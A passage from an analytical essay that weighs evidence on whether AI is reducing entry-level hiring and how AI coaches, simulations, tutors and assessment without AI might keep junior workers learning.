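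Base pay has changed much less than employment. This is the worrying combination in Zhang's model because it suggests that young workers are not accepting lower wages in exchange for training. But the pay figures leave out bonuses and shares, and starting salaries may take longer to adjust.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as "not causal estimates" and list reasons for caution. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Some of it opened before people widely used generative AI. In the latest data, the estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring depend more on the exact method, which weakens the best protection against mistaking a general slowdown for an effect of AI.

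### What happened at firms that adopted AI

Occupational exposure indicates only what AI could do, whether or not an employer uses it. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) got closer to actual use by identifying firms that had advertised for someone to build generative AI into their work. They found 10,433 such adopters, 3.7% of the roughly 281,000 firms in a database of LinkedIn résumés and job advertisements. The adopters had about 16% of the jobs.

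Junior employment moved in parallel at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then began to fall at adopters relative to other firms, and was about 9% lower after six quarters. Senior employment showed no such break. When Hosseini and Lichtinger measured from the date of each firm's first advertisement, junior employment began falling about two quarters later and was 8% lower after eight quarters. As in the payroll data, slower hiring explains most of the fall. Fewer juniors left the adopting firms than before, and slightly more were promoted.

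The May 2026 version of the paper also examines the tasks in job advertisements. After 2023, adopting firms became less likely to list AI-exposed tasks in junior posts, but they did not list more of the tasks that had belonged to seniors. In the hopeful side of Garicano and Rayo's model, juniors skip the menial work and start on something harder. Up to early 2025, firms seem to have taken away the menial work without giving beginners harder work.

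The timing is puzzling because the fall began in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared and well before AI agents could finish much junior work. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over, though they cannot test this with their data. If firms expected too much of AI, hiring could recover. The comparison between adopters and other firms also doesn't measure how many junior jobs the whole economy lost, since the other firms may have hired some of the people adopters did not.

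### Interest rates, remote work and a slow job market

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and raised them by more than five percentage points by the summer of 2023. In *The Trouble with Timing*, Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that this timing makes AI an implausible main cause of the fall in entry-level jobs. Harker, citing their analysis of 238 million job postings, notes that postings for the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in the month the rate rises began. Many of these occupations are in finance, information and professional services, which are especially sensitive to interest rates. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) reports that Iscenko and Millet work for Google, so their employer has an interest in the answer.

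Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that the occupations most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates, though their data on this are coarse and do not separate young workers from older ones. They also conceded that other forces probably explain at least some of the decline among exposed young workers before 2024, because the decline is not significant until that year once they control for each firm's overall employment. Interest rates are a weaker explanation for why the gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after rates had peaked.

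Remote work is a more interesting rival explanation because it also disrupts apprenticeship. Emanuel (2026) wrote *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* for the New York Fed with Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais. They report that the unemployment rate of college graduates under 29 rose from 3.1% in 2017–19 to 3.7% in 2022–25, while the rate for older graduates dipped slightly. Almost all of the rise among young graduates was in jobs that people can do from home. By their rough calculation, remote work explains 64% of the increase up to 2024.

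They also studied a Fortune 500 company where employees who sat near their colleagues received more feedback, especially if they were young. The company hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed and went back to hiring them when the offices reopened, except on teams spread across several locations. This supports Mollick's premise that firms hire fewer beginners when training them becomes harder, though in this case distance made the training harder. Researchers at the London School of Economics reached a similar conclusion from data on new hires in four countries, according to NPR's *Remote work -- not AI -- has sidelined recent college graduates, research finds* (2026).

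The 64% figure for remote work concerns unemployment among all young graduates up to 2024, while the payroll gap concerns employment in particular occupations up to 2026. The remaining 36% therefore cannot simply be attributed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap after controlling for remote work.

Studies of the whole workforce have found little effect. Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) reported no sign that occupations' exposure to AI was related to changes in employment or unemployment. A later analysis by the lab found only a modest effect, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. These findings are compatible with the payroll study, which also found no economy-wide job losses. People aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the workforce, so job losses among them can be too small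 to notice in the total.

In May 2026, New York Fed economists writing on the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics, found little sign in job postings of a separate AI-driven fall in demand for labour. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, argues in *Class of 2026* that AI is unlikely to be driving the weakness, because unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, whose jobs are much less exposed to it.

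Economists at the St. Louis Fed have published papers on both sides of the dispute. *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) attributes young workers' difficulties to a market in which firms hire and fire little, which hurts young people most because they depend on new vacancies. *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* attributes nearly half the rise in young workers' unemployment in the bank's district to AI-related changes in labor demand.

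Some of the disagreement comes from limits in the data. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that the main government household survey has a far smaller sample than ADP's payroll records, which makes it hard to study narrow age groups by level of exposure. ADP's records include enough young workers, but cover only employers that use ADP. A fair reading is that hiring of young people in exposed occupations has weakened, partly because of higher interest rates and remote work, and that AI probably accounts for a growing share of the decline since 2024.

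### Firms that stopped hiring beginners and firms that did not

Individual employers have made different choices about junior hiring. Garicano repeats a *New York Times* columnist's report of a technology executive whose company had stopped hiring software engineers below mid-level, a grade that usually requires three to seven years of experience. McKinsey Quarterly's *Building expertise in the age of AI* reports that Bank of America planned to bring in nearly 4,000 summer interns and campus recruits in 2026, as many as the year before.

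McKinsey Quarterly also cites a March 2026 survey of roughly 1,500 executives and senior talent leaders. Nearly three times as many expected AI to increase their entry-level hiring that year as expected it to decrease it. Human Resources Director's *Early-career hiring remains fundamental despite AI threat* (2026) reported in October that most firms would continue to hire for entry-level jobs. These are statements of intent, and a firm can keep hiring beginners while hiring fewer of them. The New York Fed's regional survey, published on Liberty Street Economics in September, covered changes firms had already made. Some had reduced hiring because of AI and others had added workers to help them use it, but the most common response was to retrain existing staff.

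### Has the break already happened?

Junior hiring has declined gradually in some occupations and at some firms, partly because of AI. The hiring data show no sudden change in the summer of 2025, when Mollick seems to place the break. The payroll gap was already 15% that July and widened by four percentage points over the following year, while Hosseini and Lichtinger trace the fall at firms that adopted AI back to early 2023. Many employers have not cut junior hiring, so "already happened" is too strong.

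However, Mollick's claim is mainly about learning, which payroll records don't measure. In the March 2026 survey, a third of employers said AI had already reduced the basic tasks that juniors build skill from.

A shortage of experts would also take years to appear. Someone who missed out on a first job in 2023 would have had only about three years' experience by 2026 if they had been hired, too little to be senior in most fields. In Zhang's model, the shortage shows up as a growing gap between senior and junior pay. Ide recommends tracking which firms and mentors young workers get, because a graduate who takes a job with a weaker mentor still counts as employed.

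## Mollick's remedies for schools and firms, and how they have been tested

Junior employees used to learn by doing useful work, such as writing reports. Mollick told Sana that organizations are used to "learning while doing" and will now have to arrange learning and work separately. Somebody must decide what beginners practise, who corrects them and how to check that they have learned. He thinks this is manageable in schools, which already control what students do and regularly test them. He worries more about companies, because most judge employees by a boss's impression of their work.

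### Practice with an AI coach

In *Co-Intelligence*, Mollick imagines two beginning architects. One learns the traditional way, producing designs and waiting for a busy mentor's comments. The other uses an AI assistant that responds to every design immediately, pointing out structural weaknesses, suggesting materials and estimating costs. The second architect gets feedback on far more designs in the same time, so Mollick expects faster progress. One reader, who published chapter notes as *Co-Intelligence, Ethan Mollick*, found the coaching idea interesting but thought Mollick was "just making all this up".

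The theory behind the example comes from Anders Ericsson. In 1993 he, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer asked violin students in Berlin to estimate how much they had practised alone since childhood. By the age of 18, the best had practised for about 7,400 hours, the good ones for 5,300 and those training as music teachers for 3,400. The researchers concluded that practice accounts for most of the differences in skill that people attribute to talent.

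Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald tested that conclusion in 2014 by pooling 88 studies. Deliberate practice explained 26% of the differences in performance between people in games, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. Ericsson replied that they had counted many activities that were not deliberate practice, such as practice without a teacher's guidance. In 2019 he and Kyle Harwell reanalysed only the studies that met his criteria and put the figure at 29%, or 61% after correcting for measurement error. These higher figures are weak evidence about lawyers or analysts, who seldom practise under a teacher as violinists do.

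The figure below 1% does not refute Mollick's remedy, because it measures how well hours of practice predict who performs best, not how much practice improves a given person. If every trainee at a firm practised for 500 hours, those hours would explain none of the differences in their performance, even if all of them had learned the job that way. Mollick needs evidence that beginners improve more with well-designed practice than with whatever they would otherwise do, and only a comparison between two kinds of training can provide it.

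The cover-letter experiments by Lira and colleagues come closest to testing AI coaching, but people who only looked at an AI-rewritten letter learned as much as those who practised with the tool. The architect in Mollick's example is supposed to benefit from rapid criticism of her own designs, whereas these experiments better support showing her someone else's good designs.

### Simulated investors and simulated patients

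Because practising on clients or patients is risky, Mollick also recommends simulation, which imitates a real situation but lets people make mistakes without doing harm. His team at Wharton had built teaching simulations for ten years, each of which could take months or years and needed game designers, programmers and fiction writers. *AI Agents and Education* (Ethan Mollick, Lilach Mollick and colleagues, 2024) describes a cheaper kind called PitchQuest, in which students practise pitching a business idea to an investor and separate copies of GPT-4 play the other roles.

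A student first fills in a survey, which includes a question about hobbies, and watches a video by a human expert. The exercise then uses five AI agents:

- The Mentor Agent helps the student prepare. It asks open-ended questions and gives hints, but refuses to write the pitch. After three questions it sends the student to the investor.
- The Investor Agent plays one of three venture capitalists, whom the student chooses. After each reply it privately grades the pitch, notes what is missing and plans its next question.
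- The Evaluator Agent reads the transcript and gives the student specific advice. Its grade determines which of two videos the student sees, one for those who did well and one for those who need more practice.
- The Progress Agent writes two sentences for the instructor about each student, one on a strength and one on a weakness.
- The Class Insights Agent combines those sentences into a report on the whole class, so that the instructor knows what to discuss.

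In one sample conversation, a student describes an app that fills the user's surroundings with digital pet dragons. The Investor Agent calls the idea fascinating and asks who would buy it. In notes hidden from the student, it gives the pitch a C because the student has named neither a target audience nor an advantage over competitors. The student has to find the answer and can try again straight away, whereas a busy manager might overlook those gaps or fill them in herself.

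Mollick and colleagues report no results on learning. They were still evaluating the exercise when they wrote, and they call for tests against other teaching methods. They found that GPT-4 role-played pitches and negotiations well but struggled with difficult conversations, conflict and ethical dilemmas. Later models may handle these better, but the weakness matters because juniors used to learn how to handle conflict by sitting in on tense client meetings, and a simulation that avoids conflict would not teach them this.

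Medicine has much better evidence that simulation works. In 2011, William McGaghie and colleagues reviewed 14 studies, with 633 learners in total, that compared simulation combined with deliberate practice against traditional clinical education. This traditional education is largely apprenticeship, so the comparison is the one needed to assess Mollick's argument. Simulation did better in all 14 studies, and the pooled correlation between the type of training and the result was 0.71, a very large effect.

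The skills in those studies included keyhole surgery, inserting a catheter into a large vein and recognising heart sounds. An examiner can break such a skill into steps and score each one, and an instructor can make trainees repeat it until they reach a set standard. Judging whether a market forecast is sensible is harder to score, and experts may disagree about the answer. The medical results therefore strongly support using simulation to teach well-defined procedures, but give weaker support for using it to teach the kind of judgment Mollick most wants to preserve. They also depended on instructors, equipment and protected time, which a firm does not provide just by giving its juniors a chatbot.

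### AI tutors outside class, tests without AI inside it

For schools, Mollick proposes that students work with AI tutors outside class and spend class time on discussion, active exercises and assessment. An AI tutor is a system set up to teach, for example by giving hints instead of answers. He would base much of the grade, perhaps 80%, on work done without AI, such as an essay written in the room or a role-playing exercise. Students could still get AI to do their homework, but they would then be unprepared for the work they have to do without it.

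He told Sana that the University of Pennsylvania team behind the Turkish school trial had since found "very large impact" from a purpose-built tutor. The newer trial, *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), involved 770 students in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. All of them had the same course materials and AI tutor, and the two groups differed only in the order of their practice problems. One group got a fixed sequence from easy to hard, while an algorithm chose each problem for the other group to keep the work challenging but manageable.

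Students with the personalized sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the final exam, as gentic.news' *GPT-4o Tutor Boosts High School Test Scores by 0.15 Standard Deviations* reports. That would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The researchers equated the gain with six to nine months of schooling, though Angel Chung, who led the work, told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate". Students new to Python gained more than those who already knew some. All the students had volunteered for the course, so they were probably more motivated than an average class.

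"Very large" overstates this result. Both groups had an AI tutor, so the trial does not show that having one is better than having none. The Turkish trial did compare students with and without AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that students whose chatbot gave hints scored 0.01 standard deviations below those without AI on the final test, which is effectively no difference. Together, the team's two trials suggest that a tutor's design matters a great deal and that choosing the right problem may be as important as explaining it well.

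*One Click Away* reports smaller gains from a longer trial in ordinary classrooms, which ran for two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Randomly assigned students used the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during their existing remedial mathematics sessions. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, which implies a gain of 0.14 for a student who took part actively all year. The AI may have added little, because the students also got Khan Academy's practice problems and the gains resemble those from Khan Academy practice.

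Only one of the tutor trials compared AI with a human teacher working one to one. Google and the education company Eedi tested a teaching model called LearnLM with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools, in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). Pupils who had chatted with LearnLM solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for those who had chatted with human tutors. An expert tutor checked every message from LearnLM and could rewrite it before the pupil saw it. In a firm, the equivalent would be a mentor reviewing an AI coach's comments, which would save less of the mentor's time than letting the coach work alone.

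### Should beginners use AI at all?

Daniel Willingham, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, proposes a stricter rule for students who use general-purpose AI on their own. In *Students should only use AI for things they already know how to do well* (Willingham, 2026), he argues that teachers assign essays and problems for the mental work involved, which AI can remove, and not because anyone needs the results. He rejects school policies that allow AI for brainstorming and editing as long as students write the text, because those stages teach something too. He would allow AI where students would learn nothing more by doing the task by hand, as when an engineering student uses a calculator for long multiplication.

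Willingham considers the objection that AI could help beginners improve their early, clumsy attempts. He answers that beginners know too little to ask good questions and will accept whatever polished version AI suggests. Some students would ask for criticism instead, but he thinks it unrealistic to expect most of them to do this, because it is harder. He exempts products made specifically to teach, so his rule is compatible with Mollick's AI tutors but conflicts with letting students use an ordinary chatbot and trusting them to learn from it.

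Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the same university, suggests in *AI in the workplace vs. AI in education* (Turner, 2026) that managers apply Willingham's points to junior staff and on-the-job training. But a junior's employer does need the product. Under the strict rule, a new analyst could use AI only for tasks she had already mastered, and would be slow at everything else. A firm could apply the rule to selected assignments and let her use AI freely on the rest.

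Others doubt that beginners gain much from AI. An, Baumer and colleagues, in *Generative AI hasn’t changed learning*, argue that AI helps experts more than it helps novices become experts, because novices lack the background knowledge to use it well. Mike Caulfield, who writes about digital literacy, thinks critics who argue this way have it backwards. According to Downes's summary (2026), *The “Experts Excel and Novices Don’t” critique gets the AI educational situation backwards*, Caulfield replies that if people need knowledge to do impressive things with AI, students who want to do those things have a reason to learn. He bases this on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", the range of tasks that a learner can manage with help but not yet alone.

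Caulfield's reply works when students can see that their results are poor and care enough to improve them. A student building something ambitious may find that AI keeps failing until she understands the subject, but one who only needs a passing grade on a standard essay gets an acceptable essay immediately and has no such reason to study. As AI improves, teachers will have to set harder projects to preserve that reason. Willingham is more persuasive about routine assignments, which make up most of school and much of junior work.

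### What a firm would have to change

Mollick wants firms to add friction "at the right points", so that juniors have to think before AI gives them an answer. He also suggests setting aside time without AI and judging people on the work they produce then. In a logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, people asked for less help when each request cost more, which supports adding friction. A ban on AI is harder to enforce, as Shen and Tamkin found in their pilots, and a junior with a deadline has more to gain from breaking it.

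Formal assessment would give juniors a reason to do the work themselves. Mollick suggests a presentation after which colleagues "grill" the speaker, or a professional exam like those for accountants. He gives no results from firms that have adopted either to protect learning. The medical studies lend some support for assessment, because simulation training often requires trainees to reach a fixed standard. But an exam can narrow what people learn to what it covers, so live questioning about a junior's own work probably suits open-ended jobs better.

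A market report illustrates how these remedies would fit together. Suppose a manager needs to know whether a heat pump maker should start selling in Poland. An AI agent could write the report in an hour. Under these remedies, a junior analyst instead spends two days on her own draft, including an estimate of the market's size. An AI coach then questions her assumptions without rewriting anything. After revising, she presents to a simulated client, who asks why her forecast ignores a rival's recent price cut. She then compares her report with one by the agent and works out why they differ. Finally, her manager questions her for half an hour without AI, and the real client receives the best version she and her manager can put together.

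The analyst does the searching and estimating that AI would otherwise do, and the manager finds out what she understands. No study has tested this combination, and the evidence for its parts comes mostly from schoolchildren, medical trainees and people writing cover letters.

It is also expensive. In an invented example, the analyst's time costs $50 an hour and the manager's $150. If the agent writes a report and the manager spends an hour checking it, her time costs $150. If the analyst writes it, sixteen hours of the analyst's time and two of the manager's cost $1,100. The firm pays $950 extra for a report that may be no better, or $11,400 a year if the analyst writes one a month, so a manager with a budget would choose the agent. She would also need a reward for teaching, such as a bonus or promotion that depends partly on how well her juniors answer questions without AI, because otherwise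 the two hours would count against her.

### Who pays, and why would they?

A firm that pays for this training may lose the analyst to a rival, which is the poaching problem that Becker described. Luis Rayo suggested to Kellogg Insight, among other things, that trainees repay the firm by accepting lower pay for an extended period after they qualify. This would work for beginners who have little money, but it requires a contract that binds them even when a competitor offers more. Governments could instead subsidize apprenticeships through grants or loans.

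Brookings' *To save entry-level jobs from AI, look to the medical residency model* proposes residencies for white-collar work. A resident in consulting would attend client presentations from the first day, watch how senior colleagues handle objections and gradually take the lead. American taxpayers support hospital training through Medicare, the public health insurance programme, but under this proposal companies would pay for the residencies. Firms that automate entry-level roles would contribute to a shared fund, which would spread the cost across firms that benefit from trained workers, including those that poach them. In practice, it would be hard to decide who owes money, because most of the fall in junior employment came from slower hiring, and a firm that never advertises a job leaves no record of having automated it.

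Mollick accepts that firms that reward only output will not train people voluntarily. He says companies are not built to tolerate a learning process, and that making productivity the only goal leads to more slides and documents that nobody needs. But he argues that leaders set the incentives and can change them. If a junior's promotion depended on work she did without AI, she would have a reason to struggle through it.

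In the Axios interview *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026), Madison Mills asked Mollick whether chief executives under pressure for profits would make such choices. He replied that most of those he talks to do not want pure automation, because replacing everyone with AI does not build a competitive advantage. He also wants public policy to favor augmentation, in which AI helps people do their jobs, over automation.

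That addresses a different worry from the one about training. A firm could follow Mollick's advice on automation, keep all its experienced staff, give them excellent AI and gain an advantage over its competitors while teaching no beginners. The effects of the missing training would appear only when those experts retired. A policy that favours augmentation would protect apprenticeship only if it also rewarded firms for training people.
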